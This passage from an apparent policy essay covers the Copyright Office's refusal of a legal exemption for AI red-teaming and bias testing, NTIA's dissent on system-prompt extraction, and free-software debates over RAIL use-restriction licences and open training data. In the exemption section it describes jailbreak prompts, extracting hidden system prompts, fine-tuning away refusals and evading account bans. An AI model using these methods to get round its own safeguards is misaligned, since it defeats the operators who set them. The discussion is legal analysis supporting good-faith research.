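Jonathan Weiss, an individual, made the original AI request, which the Copyright Office labelled Class 4. He wanted researchers to be able to get around access controls on generative AI models to look for biases related to race, gender and other sensitive matters. Three organisations backed him: HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with hackers who report flaws; the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research; and OpenPolicy. They wanted the exemption to cover other harmful output too, such as sexual imagery and copied material. A group of academic researchers joined them. Hacking Policy Council's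 *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records a later meeting at which Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre represented the academics, and both groups asked for an exemption "not limited to security or safety".

Supporters wanted a new exemption because the existing one covered good-faith security research, and a model that discriminates by race may not have a security flaw in the usual sense. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner both wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of research into AI's trustworthiness.

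The U.S. Copyright Office's account of the written comments does not list EFF, the FSF, the SFC or Mozilla on either side, and none of them appears among the speakers in the Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024). The SFC did speak at another hearing in the same review, on repairs to commercial and industrial equipment.

In March 2024, while the request was pending, more than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter to AI companies about the same problem. They asked the companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith, and to protect those people from losing their accounts.

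A trade association for app developers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners opposed Class 4. The disc licensing bodies feared that, as manufacturers built AI into players and televisions, an exemption for AI systems would let people break the protection on films. The copyright owners made a better objection by pointing out that the supporters had not identified a specific lock on any model or explained why their research required breaking one. They argued that the researchers' obstacle was the companies' terms of service, and the Office has no power to release anyone from a contract.

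The supporters answered with a list of barriers: account requirements, rate limits (caps on how many requests a user can send in a given time), and safeguards.

### Why the Copyright Office refused

The Office first narrowed the request to hosted models, because the supporters had given no example of section 1201 hindering research on models that people run themselves. One of the supporters' sources observed that independent testing focuses on Meta's downloadable models because nobody can close the tester's account.

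The Office then accepted much of the case for the research, agreeing that the work was valuable and that all four factors courts weigh in deciding fair use would favour it. The request failed because, in the Office's view, the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own servers and would remain even if section 1201 did not exist.

The Office found that a login does control access, so hacking one could violate section 1201. But the researchers were signing in with valid credentials, even if they had opened a new account after a ban. Most district courts that have considered the question hold that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the user lacks permission. The Office also found that a rate limit does not meet the statute's definition of an access control, because it requires users to limit their requests, not to supply a key.

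The Office reasoned that filters, a provider's hidden instructions and refusal training do not require anyone to supply a key before using the model, and that an almost endless variety of prompts will get an answer. Researchers sometimes write prompts meant to draw out answers that the safeguards should prevent. Such prompts may defeat the safeguards' purpose, but the Office saw no evidence that a model processes them differently from other prompts, or that they disable anything. People also call writing these prompts "jailbreaking", but the Office distinguished it from jailbreaking a phone, which gives the owner access to the operating system.

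The Office dealt more briefly with further training that weakens a model's refusals. It thought refusal training was unlikely to count as an access control, partly because researchers had found that further training can weaken it by accident. It also doubted that users of a hosted model ever reach a copyrighted work behind these barriers, and noted that nobody has settled whether copyright protects models at all.

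The evidence of harm did not persuade the Office. The supporters cited a study that limited its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. They also cited an article on images that resemble copyrighted works. The image service Midjourney repeatedly banned one of the article's authors, who opened new accounts and finished the project. Both examples show companies obstructing tests, but section 1201 did not deter anyone in either case. The Office wanted examples of specific research that somebody had abandoned because of the law, though it said it did not need to see a lawsuit or a threatening letter. Such examples are hard to document because people rarely write papers about studies they decided not to run.

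Its last reason, which opponents of section 1201 might appreciate, is that an exemption could imply that everyone it didn't cover was breaking the law, when most of them probably were not.

### Where NTIA disagreed

NTIA supported an exemption, although it agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits. They disagreed about the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a provider gives a model. NTIA considered it circumvention for a researcher's prompt to extract those instructions from a model trained not to reveal them, but the Office did not.

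NTIA's position has some merit because a system prompt is an existing document that its author wants to keep from users and that may be copyrighted. By contrast, most forbidden answers are new text that the model writes on request, so it is difficult to say which existing work the researcher has gained access to. Even so, NTIA's reading would turn a model's refusal to repeat something into a legally protected lock, which could make ordinary conversation with a chatbot legally risky.

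The two agencies also read the evidence differently. NTIA gave weight to academics who said that section 1201 itself discouraged them, apart from any fear of account bans. It argued that the statute could still do harm where a user agreement also applied, because breaking the agreement may carry a lighter penalty. If the Office refused the exemption, NTIA wanted it to say explicitly which activities fell outside the law, and the Office largely did so.

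NTIA's proposed exemption would not have required researchers to own the device or have the operator's permission. The Register said she would have "significant reservations" about that. Past exemptions were for people who had lawfully acquired a device or a work, but this one would mainly cover the use of other people's servers, where heavy testing costs the operator money and might affect its ability to offer free or cheap services.

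### What still deters testers

Supporters saw the refusal as a partial win, as in the title of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* ("red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults). Researchers now have a detailed official opinion that common testing methods fall outside section 1201. However, that opinion is based on the evidence in one review, and a court could disagree.

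An exemption would also not prevent account bans. A provider does not need a law to close an account, and a researcher who loses one may lose other projects that depend on it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a paper by Longpre and his co-authors, had argued for the same protections as the open letter and said that legal protection alone would not prevent suspensions. The Office quoted that statement as evidence that an exemption would not help. This was partly fair, but the paper had called for protection from both legal action and suspensions.

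A company's terms of service can also forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. If a customer tries anyway, the company can sue for breach of contract, even if an exemption from section 1201 covers what the customer did.

Computer-misuse law is harder to assess. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held, as EFF had urged, that people do not commit this crime merely by using information for a forbidden purpose if they are entitled to access it. Since 2022 the Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Neither the ruling nor the policy clearly protects someone who returns to a service after being banned. The policy also has the same gap as the older copyright exemption, because research into bias may not count as security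 research. After the refusal, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the department was exploring protection under the act for people who disclose flaws in AI systems.

### A hosted model and an encrypted one

Suppose a researcher tests whether a hosted model gives women and men different career advice by typing in questions and comparing the answers. Under the Copyright Office's reasoning, she would not be circumventing a digital lock, even if the model is supposed to refuse some of her questions. But she may be breaking her contract with the provider, which can cut off her access before she finishes.

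Alternatively, she might buy a device that stores the same model in encrypted form, and decrypt the weights to study them directly. Nobody could stop her work by closing an account. But the statute lists decrypting an encrypted work as an example of circumvention, and encryption requires a key, so it fits the definition of an access control much better than a model's refusal does. She might argue that the weights have no copyright because a training process produced them. That could help if the encrypted file held only weights, but it may well also hold ordinary program code, which generally does have copyright.

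No existing exemption plainly covers studying bias. The one for phones allows owners to run or remove apps, and others cover repair and security research. If she gave other researchers a tool for decrypting the file, the ban on tools would also apply, and no temporary exemption can lift it.

The Office did not rule on a case like this, so the comparison is an inference from the statute and from the Office's reasoning about hosted models. If the inference is right, researchers face more legal risk under section 1201 when they own the machine than when they use somebody else's, which is roughly the opposite of what believers in owner control would want. An open-weight model published without encryption avoids the problem because the file has no lock to break.

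### The review due to finish in 2027

Petitions for the next review closed on 24 August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On 28 October, the Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. It intends to renew every existing exemption for which it received a petition except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew enough opposition to need a full examination. The Office's overview identifies the subject of only one numbered class, software repair, so it doesn't show whether there was another petition on AI research.

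Supporters must file their first comments by 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due a month later. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. Anyone who seeks an exemption for AI research again would have a better chance with evidence that section 1201 stopped a study, or with a case involving encrypted weights, where the law more obviously applies.

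### Whether safeguards should have the law behind them

Anti-DRM principles apply most directly to the encrypted device. Under the GPL's approach, a company could train a model to refuse requests and put filters around it, but the company would have no legal power to stop an owner from removing these safeguards on her own machine. This holds whether or not refusal training counts as a form of lockdown. EFF's argument against print blocking supports the same conclusion. These conclusions extend positions on DRM and printers, and none of the organisations argued for them in the Class 4 proceedings.

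A serious argument on the other side is that breaking the lock on a film loses the studio money, but a model without safeguards might help someone injure people who had nothing to do with the device or its maker. That may justify some law against removing safeguards from dangerous models, but it does not justify using section 1201, which takes no account of danger. The statute would protect the locks on harmless and dangerous models equally, provided there was copyrighted material behind them, and would apply to bias researchers as well as criminals. NTIA has complained that over the past two decades manufacturers have used access controls to hinder independent repair, and software vendors have used them to resist research that might expose flaws. AI companies would be tempted to use them in similar ways.

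The principles help much less with hosted models. A person who breaks into a provider's servers to switch off a filter is not taking control of her own computer, so someone who opposes DRM can consistently want the break-in to be illegal. The case for protecting people who test hosted models has to rest on other grounds, such as free speech and the public's interest in knowing how these systems behave.

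## Freedom to run a program for any purpose, and model licences that forbid uses

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies, but can attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Tens of thousands of models have such licences. The free software movement rejected conditions of this kind for ordinary programs about ten years before a well-known language model was first released with one.

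### Torture, spinach and pens

Stallman's 2012 essay *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* gives the fullest argument against these conditions. He explains that freedom 0 does not put anyone above the law. Someone who uses a free program to commit fraud is still guilty of fraud, so a licence condition against fraud would add nothing in a country that already punishes it.

Stallman's next example is torture, which states often condone. A licence might forbid it, but the developer would have to enforce the licence through the courts, and the torturer may be the government. When victims of US torture have sued, judges have dismissed the cases because the treatment was a national security secret. He expects that a software developer would fare no better, and that businesses with powerful lobbies could escape enforcement in much the same way.

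He gives four examples of private activities that a licence might forbid: causing pain to animals with backbones, drawing Muhammad, experimenting on embryonic stem cells, and copying music without permission. The animal rights group PETA proposed a licence with the first of these bans. He doubts that courts would enforce such conditions. Free software licences rely on copyright, and he thinks it dangerous to stretch copyright that far. He asks whether readers would like books to come with conditions on how they may use the information inside.

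He would object even if the conditions were enforceable, because people disagree about ethics. He himself considers all four activities legitimate. He is not a pacifist, and he has encouraged armies to adopt free software so that they can check it for back doors.

Disagreement over which uses to ban becomes a practical problem when many programs have to work together. An operating system contains hundreds of components by different authors. If each author could add a personal ban, one component might be off limits for processing pork and another for processing spinach. Users would have to check the licence of every component involved before starting any job. Stallman predicts that most people would give up and use proprietary systems.

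His last argument is that developers should not have the power to control what people do with their programs. He compares a program to a pen, which someone could use to write an order to torture a dissident, but whose maker should still not control what buyers write. In his view, developers can act on their values only by choosing which features to build. They have no duty to write a feature that would mainly serve activities they disapprove of.

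Torture by a government is close to the worst case for a licence, since the government has so much influence over the courts. Companies are easier to deter. The programmer Douglas Crockford once released code on the condition that people use it for good and not evil. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who drafts software licences, recalls in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?* (2023) that, by Crockford's account, IBM kept asking for waivers. Mitchell takes this as proof that big companies respect even very vague terms. It also supports Stallman to some extent, since the condition created work for a company that presumably planned no evil use.

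### Fields of endeavour

The sixth criterion of the OSI's Open Source Definition similarly forbids a licence from restricting anyone's use of a program in a particular field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, observe that the common open source licences therefore cannot limit use by application. A developer who wants to forbid some uses needs a different licence.

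The OSI applies this principle to AI in its Open Source AI Definition, which carries over the four freedoms, including use for any purpose. According to McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, the OSI began work on that definition partly because licences with use restrictions were spreading. McDuff and colleagues, who helped to create such licences, agree that the licences contradict the four freedoms. The FSF goes further than the OSI, whose rule settles only what may be called open source. A developer could break that rule without the OSI calling her unethical.

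### From the Hippocratic License to BLOOM

Some programmers wanted restrictions anyway. Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License in 2019 to forbid uses of software that violate human rights. Others wrote their own licences, and by February 2020 Dirk Riehle, a professor of open source in Bavaria, was writing about how to sort out the "ethical licensing mess". Mitchell (2020) answered his post in *This Mess We're In*. The Turing Way, a handbook for researchers, groups these "ethical source" licences with the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) and notes that neither kind is free or open source by the usual definitions.

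RAIL applied the idea to machine learning, and some of its licences cover source code. One, listed in AboutCode's licence database, forbids using the code to predict crimes, to diagnose illness without human oversight, or to set insurance premiums. The insurance ban illustrates Stallman's problem with other people's ethics, because setting premiums is an ordinary part of an insurer's business.

Danish Contractor and colleagues set out the theory of licences that forbid certain uses in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, a 2022 conference paper. That year BigScience, a research collaboration, put it into practice with BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters. In the licence, dated 19 May 2022, BigScience (2022) explained that it had used the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for the resources used to develop BLOOM, but had changed the terms for the model itself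 to promote both open access and responsible use. In August it published a general version for other models, the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* (2022), usually shortened to OpenRAIL-M. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted a licence from the same family.

### How a RAIL licence works

Responsible AI Licenses' *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL licence as one that restricts how people may use a model and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose at least the same restrictions on the next user. An "Open" RAIL licence otherwise lets people use, change, share and sell the model freely.

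McDuff and colleagues ran a website that assembled custom RAIL licences from 25 clauses. Ten of the clauses went into every licence. They include bans on use for "weaponry or warfare", on medical advice from unaccredited systems, and on imitating a real person's voice or appearance without consent. Another forbids use in law enforcement, including any attempt to predict that "a natural person will commit a crime".

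Anyone who passes on a model under OpenRAIL-M must include the licence's use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their agreement with the recipient, but may otherwise choose their own terms. This resembles copyleft, except that the recipient inherits prohibitions.

McDuff, Korjakow, Cambo and colleagues explain in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (2024) that a licensor can go to court for an injunction or damages if someone breaks the rules. Under Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the licensor decides whether to sue and also reserves a right to restrict forbidden uses remotely. That right has little practical effect on a copy running on somebody's own computer, unless the licensor has built in a way to reach it. Such a mechanism would be a form of lockdown, and an advocate of owner control would have to oppose it for the same reasons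 as a lock on a phone. The FSF does not make that argument in the published extracts of its statement on RAIL, but it follows closely from the movement's position on devices.

### What the licences' authors hope for

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), the group that maintains the RAIL licences, does not expect them to stop a determined criminal. Its first argument for them is that fear of what people will do with a researcher's work can discourage the researcher from publishing it. If BigScience's members would otherwise have kept BLOOM to themselves, the restrictions gave the public a model it would not have had. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) credits RAIL licences with enabling BLOOM's release. Stallman's essay does not address the possibility that a program would otherwise go unpublished, because he compares restricted programs only with free ones.

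The authors also expect the licences to deter forbidden uses even when nobody sues, since a user can never be sure that nobody will. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), a member of the RAIL initiative, argues more broadly that such licences could become a social institution and shape what AI developers consider acceptable. Community norms can work without a court, but they depend on people reading the licence and keeping it attached to the model.

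McDuff and colleagues present use clauses as an option for developers and do not say that every licence needs one. They also report that PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, prefers models that are highly open but whose licence "does not allow unethical usage".

### The FSF's verdict

The FSF's licensing and compliance manager set out its position in April 2026. Its summary, which the blogger wxie (2026) reproduces in *RAIL*, is that RAIL licences, like any licence that denies users their freedom, are "by definition nonfree and unethical". "Nonfree" follows from freedom 0, but the FSF gave further reasons for "unethical", which Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes at length.

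The FSF also objects that RAIL licences do not require developers to supply the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model, or the source code for training, testing and running it, all of which users need to control their own computing. A company can therefore forbid harmful uses while keeping its users dependent on it, and the FSF thinks the word "responsible" then helps to market an unethical product. It also argues that banning some people from a program prevents them from using it for the common good. It would prefer public support for free tools, strong copyleft licences, and copyrights held by organisations that can afford to enforce copyleft.

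The FSF is right that RAIL licences don't require developers to release source code or training data, but neither do permissive licences such as MIT, which the FSF accepts as free. A developer who uses a RAIL licence can also publish a great deal, as BigScience did with its development resources. The complaint applies better to the word "responsible" in the licences' name. A developer who forbids surveillance and publishes only the weights has been responsible in one respect, but users still cannot find out how she made the model.

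In January 2025 the FSF had judged the licence of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, in similar terms. Slashdot's *FSF: Meta's License for Its Llama 3.1 AI Model* reports that the FSF told people not to use the licence or any software released under it. The FSF also made an argument that is not in Stallman's essay, that by deciding what people may do, Meta was claiming powers that only democratically elected governments should exercise, through lawmaking. The licence forbids harms such as harassment, but it also serves Meta's commercial interests by setting conditions on naming and marketing and requiring very large platforms to get separate permission from Meta.

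Free Software Foundation Europe, the FSF's sister organisation, took a similar position in its slides for FOSDEM (2024), a developers' conference. It listed behavioural restrictions as barriers to use and reuse and as hurdles to improvement. EFF, the SFC and Mozilla do not appear to have taken a position on RAIL licences. The SFC's mission suggests that it would agree with the FSF. EFF's view of a private licence that forbids surveillance is harder to infer from its work on censorship and surveillance.

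### Could anyone enforce these terms?

Kate Downing, a lawyer who writes about open source, argued in 2023 that RAIL's restrictions are so vague that courts would probably refuse to enforce some of them. She also raised the doctrine of copyright misuse, which can stop copyright owners from using their rights to control things that copyright does not cover. She set these doubts aside and proposed two ways to close the gaps in the licences' enforcement.

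Mitchell agreed with her about the gaps but not about vagueness. Courts strike down vague criminal laws because nobody should go to prison under a rule they could not understand. Contracts are different, since people choose to enter them. When a contract's wording is unclear, a court normally works out what it means, from the context or a dictionary if necessary. In extreme cases a court can find the whole agreement too indefinite to enforce, but that would not help the user of a model, who would then have no licence.

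Mitchell argues persuasively that, in practice, companies worth suing stay well away from anything broad terms might cover, so a vague ban has "splash damage" on uses its author never meant to forbid. He regards this as a common drafting tactic. It should alarm anyone who cares about freedom 0, because the cautious and law-abiding give up the most.

Mitchell (2023) is more critical of the licence's enforcement terms in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. He imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass him online. OpenRAIL-M obliges the company to make the ban on harassment enforceable, but does not clearly oblige it to enforce the ban. Mitchell cannot tell whether BigScience could sue the harasser, or the company for doing nothing, or whether he could sue anyone himself. He compares this with the case against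 Vizio by the Software Freedom Conservancy, which claims rights under the GPL as a buyer of televisions, not as an author of the code.

Mitchell argues that a stronger licence could settle these questions by making later developers enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to earlier ones, and by letting victims of misuse sue. Because OpenRAIL-M does not clearly do any of this, he wonders how much its drafters wanted to stop abuse and how much they wanted to express concern about it.

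A more basic weakness, according to Chae and colleagues, is that copyright may not cover weights at all. If it does not, anyone can copy them without permission, and the licence binds only people who agreed to it as a contract. American courts are often sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Chae and colleagues add that developers of open-weight models, unlike providers of hosted ones, usually have no practical way to see how people use their models.

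Copyleft applied to weights would have the same problem, so this is not an argument for the GPL over RAIL. Chae and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to the FSF. They think standard open source licences suit these models badly, and they want new licences with use restrictions that courts could enforce.

### How many models carry such terms

Hugging Face is the main website for sharing models. In May 2025 McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models there and found a licence on almost 650,000. They count any licence that restricts use as RAIL, whatever its name, and report that 12.1% of models have a RAIL licence and 61.5% an open source one. These must be shares of the licensed models, since 61.5% of all the models would be more than a million. Over 75,000 models therefore have use restrictions.

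They describe this as growing adoption, and the number of models has grown. But the share may have fallen. Their 2024 paper put it above 20% after rapid growth from mid-2022, though the two papers may have counted slightly differently.

Most models on Hugging Face have few users, so the popular ones matter more. Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most downloaded in January 2026:

| Terms | Share of the 500 |
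|---|---|
| Permissive open source licence | 61.4% |
| Custom licence containing use restrictions, such as Llama's or RAIL | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma, with a separate policy on prohibited uses | 3.4% |

Many of the permissively licensed models are from Alibaba's Qwen family, which makes up 19.2% of the 500. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licences nor the models' documentation mentions it. Chae and colleagues conclude that the Apache licence, which most Qwen models use, allows no extra limits on use. A user who ignored the policy would probably be within their rights.

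Some prominent developers have dropped their restrictions. DeepSeek attached use clauses to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Gemma's terms banned sexual chatbots, among other things, until April 2026, when Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google promised developers they would no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". This explanation supports Stallman's prediction that people will avoid restricted software if they have a choice. Stable Diffusion, however, went from a RAIL licence to an open source one and back again.

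The restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on a model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models into 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where an application incorporated a model, its developers had removed restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes the same pattern in modified versions of models. When a modified version of Gemma had a new licence, it was most often Apache or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's bans on certain uses.

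This does not mean that a third of those applications do anything harmful. Most of their developers probably never read the list. But later users will not see it either, which is a serious problem for a licence meant to deter forbidden uses and spread norms. McDuff and colleagues concede that tools for checking whether users obey are "severely lacking" and that no court has tested the clauses.

Stallman's fear of incompatible bans has come only partly true. The fifteen optional clauses on McDuff and colleagues' website allow 32,768 combinations, not counting the choice of licence type. In practice, the most popular optional clause appears in only a quarter of the 308 licences people generated, and much of the wording in well-known licences overlaps. A developer who combines three models still has to read all their licences, but is more likely to find three similar bans on harassment than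 unrelated bans on, say, pork and spinach.

### Is copyleft a restriction too?

Several commenters on Slashdot's report accused the FSF of inconsistency. They argued that the GPL also restricts people, as do its installation rule for locked devices and the Affero GPL (AGPL), a version for server software.

The usual reply is that passing a program on is different from running it. In *Freedom or Power?*, Kuhn and Stallman give this distinction a moral basis by defining freedom as being able to make decisions that mainly affect oneself, and power as being able to make decisions that affect others more than oneself. On this view, running a program is freedom, but choosing the licence for other people's copies is power, which copyleft limits.

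RAIL's supporters could use Kuhn and Stallman's definition of power to defend their licences. A police officer who uses a model to decide whom to watch is making a decision that affects others far more than herself. By that definition she is exercising power, and a licence that stops her limits power just as copyleft does. The distinction between running a program and passing it on does not answer this argument, because some of the worst things people do with software involve only running it.

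The AGPL also makes it harder to separate conditions on running a program from conditions on distributing it. Anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets others use it over a network must offer them the source code, even without having given anybody a copy. The FSF wrote this licence and considers it free.

The better distinction is that neither the GPL nor the AGPL requires anyone to ask what a program is for. The same duties apply to a hospital, a casino and an army, and they concern fairly definite things, such as whether the source code is available. Somebody applying a RAIL licence has to find out what a user is doing and judge whether it counts as exploitation or deception. Outsiders can usually see distribution, but use is often private, so serious enforcement would require some way of watching users. Doctorow's argument about banned programs applies here, because a rule about what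 people do on their own computers creates a demand for computers that report on them.

Copyleft does differ from use restrictions, but that doesn't show that use restrictions are always wrong. Copyleft protects people who receive a copy of a program, while a RAIL licence tries to protect people who may never use the model. The FSF argues that protecting them should be left to the law.

### A police force that predicts burglars

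Suppose a city police force wants to run an open-weight model on its own computers to score residents by how likely they are to commit burglary.

If the model has an OpenRAIL-M licence, this use breaks it. The force's lawyers might notice and stop the project, which is how RAIL licences are meant to deter misuse. Stallman's example of torture understates the chance of this, because a city could not plausibly claim that its burglary statistics are a national security secret. If the lawyers do not notice, the licensor has to learn about a system running inside a police station, decide a lawsuit is worth the money, and persuade a court that the licence binds the force.

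The licence has more effect if the police force buys the system from a contractor. The contractor must put the ban into its contract with the force, which would then forbid the use the product is sold for. The contractor is also easier to find than the force's own programmers, especially if the city publishes its contracts. But it can avoid the ban by building on one of the many capable models released under the Apache or MIT licence. A criminologist who wants to test whether such predictions discriminate by race may worry more than the contractor, because the ban could be read to cover her experiment and she has no legal department to advise her.

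The GPL allows the police force to use the software to predict anything, and to modify it for its own use without publishing anything. A contractor that supplies the system must give the police the source code and the right to change and share it, although it is difficult to say what counts as source code for a model's weights. The police could then inspect the system, correct it and switch suppliers. Residents would benefit only if the police chose to share the code with them or with an independent expert.

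The FSF's reasoning about Llama implies that residents who object should ask their legislature for a ban. The European Union has a narrow ban. Its AI Act forbids using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. Where no such law exists, the GPL gives residents nothing to invoke against the police. OpenRAIL-M does forbid what the police are doing, but on Mitchell's reading it is unclear whether residents could sue them for it.

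## What a user must receive to control a model

A police force that gets a burglary-prediction system under the GPL receives its source code. If the system is a trained model, that code may do little more than load the weights, combine them with the input and return a score, and much the same code could run a weather model. The police would learn almost nothing from the code about why one resident scored higher than another. So advocates have had to ask what else a user needs, and they disagree mainly about training data.

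### Weights, data and training code

*Explain why freedom matters here* is a suggestion to the deep-learning team of Debian, a Linux-based operating system that volunteers maintain. It uses the example of software that moderates comments on a website. The software's decision about each comment depends on the model, even though the model may look like mere data.

A website's moderation software might keep deleting harmless comments written in one dialect. With only the program code, the website can make the software less strict or switch it off. If it also has the weights, it can train the model further on correctly labelled comments in that dialect. That may fix the deletions, but the website still won't know what caused them or what else went wrong for the same reason. With the training data, the website might find that the people who labelled the examples had marked the dialect as abusive.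 If it had the training code and settings too, it could correct the labels and train a new model from scratch, if it could pay for the computing.

Stallman considered the status of models in August 2023, during a discussion among developers of Emacs, the GNU Project's text editor. Someone had asked whether models were "just data" or more like object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. Stallman didn't think the question was crucial, because models are certainly "part of the control over the system's behavior" and so ought to have a free licence. None of the examples he had heard of had one, because companies either kept the model secret on a server or published it under a licence that restricted freedom 0. He called his conclusion tentative, and it did not cover training data.

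### The FSF's unfinished criteria

The Free Software Foundation has since gone further. Its *Free Software Supporter* (2024) announced a working group on free machine learning applications and gave its preliminary view that the software must be free and that the training data and related scripts must respect users' four freedoms. The wording that FOSS Force quotes covers "all its training data". A developer would not meet that standard by publishing a list of web addresses, or by supplying data that users may read but not change or share.

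At a Free Software Foundation talk in February 2025, Kooyman and Siewicz said they did not think weights were enough because, as far as they knew, further training could not remove a bias that a model had already learned. Users therefore needed to be able to retrain the model from scratch. They were right to also put this to the audience as an open question, because further training can make a bias much less noticeable, just as it can weaken refusals. That is enough for some purposes, but it is hard for users to know how much of the bias remains.

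The FSF insists that an application is either free or nonfree. When someone asked about the environmental damage from machine learning, the speakers replied that they could no longer call the result free if they built in a limitation, even one that would benefit the world.

Advocates find private training data a harder case. *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a thread on the OSI's forum, quotes the FSF's statement that a developer may have "valid moral reasons" for withholding training data such as personal medical records. The FSF would make no exception to its criteria and would still call the whole application nonfree, but it says using the application "could be ethically excusable".

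An audience member at the talk raised a stronger case, a system that detects images of child sexual abuse. Its developers need such images for training, and nobody should publish them. The speakers said they were considering whether a nonfree system might sometimes be morally justifiable, but did not commit to an answer. They also compared such systems to Java programs that had free licences but depended on nonfree software to run, until somebody wrote a free replacement. The FSF called those programs "free but trapped". The comparison is optimistic, because nobody can write a free replacement for a patient's medical history as they can for a Java platform, though synthetic records might sometimes be enough.

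The speakers expected that finishing the criteria would not take years. In May 2026 the Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team* page still described them as a work in progress, and the directory assessed only the software part of each application.

### The OSI and "data information"

The OSI finished first, with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The site carrying the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) still listed that version in December 2026. To let people use, study, modify and share a system, the Open Source Initiative requires a developer to provide:

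- **data information**, detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system";
- **code**, meaning the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, with the settings used;
- **parameters**, meaning the weights and other configuration settings.

Data information means a complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share. It covers where the data came from, how the developer chose it, and how people labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or that third parties provide, even for a fee, and say where to get it. A developer who publishes only weights must still meet these requirements to call them open source.

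The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains the choice by noting that laws that let people train on data often stop them from sharing it. The OSI wants open source AI to exist in medicine and other fields with such limits. It argues that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche while proprietary developers trained on everything else. It also says that data is not a model's source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data. Volunteers who helped with the definition judged the code for training and data processing more important than the data. The OSI adds that developers must share any data that the law lets others copy, modify and reshare, though the definition itself does not clearly require this.

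The OSI gives the example of a hospital that reads the description of another developer's records and builds a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. This works for a hospital, but a patients' group that suspects the model is biased has no records to substitute. When the data is withheld, the developer can correct a wrong label and retrain, while everyone else has only a description of how the data was labelled. The OSI's claim that outsiders can build on a system with the same information as its original developers is therefore not true of withheld data.

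In the forum thread, a reply on the OSI's behalf pointed out that the FSF agrees that data isn't source code in the usual sense. The two organizations disagree instead about whether users should be able to do everything the developer can, or only what is needed to make useful changes.

Bradley Kuhn, policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, objected that the definition does not require that others be able to reproduce a large language model. The OSI settled on a weaker rule because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, and Kuhn criticised that reasoning too. He had spent decades trying to keep free software activists and the OSI in broad agreement. He wrote on the Conservancy's site that he could no longer promise people that whatever the OSI calls open source gives them all the rights they deserve.

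### The SFC's ideal and Debian's argument

The Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) describes the best system its committee could imagine instead of setting a minimum standard. The committee first met in 2022, after Microsoft's GitHub announced its Copilot programming assistant. It feared that if it set a minimum, companies would claim that whatever they produced was "FOSS enough", meaning close enough to free and open source software (FOSS). The statement covers only programming assistants. The ideal assistant's software, weights and training settings would be under a FOSS licence, and all its training data would be available on the internet under a FOSS licence too. The assistant would also warn users when it repeated training data word for word, and help them add the right licence notices.

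In the SFC's statement, people would use the assistant only to write FOSS, "and never for proprietary software". A licence that imposed this condition would breach freedom 0, one of the movement's own principles, just as a RAIL licence does. The SFC did not propose such a licence, and it said the statement was neither prescriptive nor a definition.

Debian's developers argued over the same problem in May 2025. Debian applies its free software guidelines to everything it distributes, not only to programs, so a developer could not get nonfree weights into its main collection by calling them data. A message in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025) gives the example of Alien Arena, a game with a free engine and nonfree artwork. Debian keeps both out of its main collection, with the engine in a section called "contrib" and the artwork in "non-free", while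 the Linux distributions Fedora and Mageia put both in their main collections.

The debaters also cared about why the data was missing. Russ Allbery was wary of extending an exception for missing data to people who delete it on purpose. Stefano Zacchiroli agreed in his reply, but asked about developers who are willing to share their data and cannot because its licensing is unclear. He considered data that isn't open "less nasty" than nonfree code. These were individual views, not a decision by Debian. A reader's comment at LWN (2024) had already pointed out that an earlier Debian document on AI carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the project.

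### Three releases, and two harder ones

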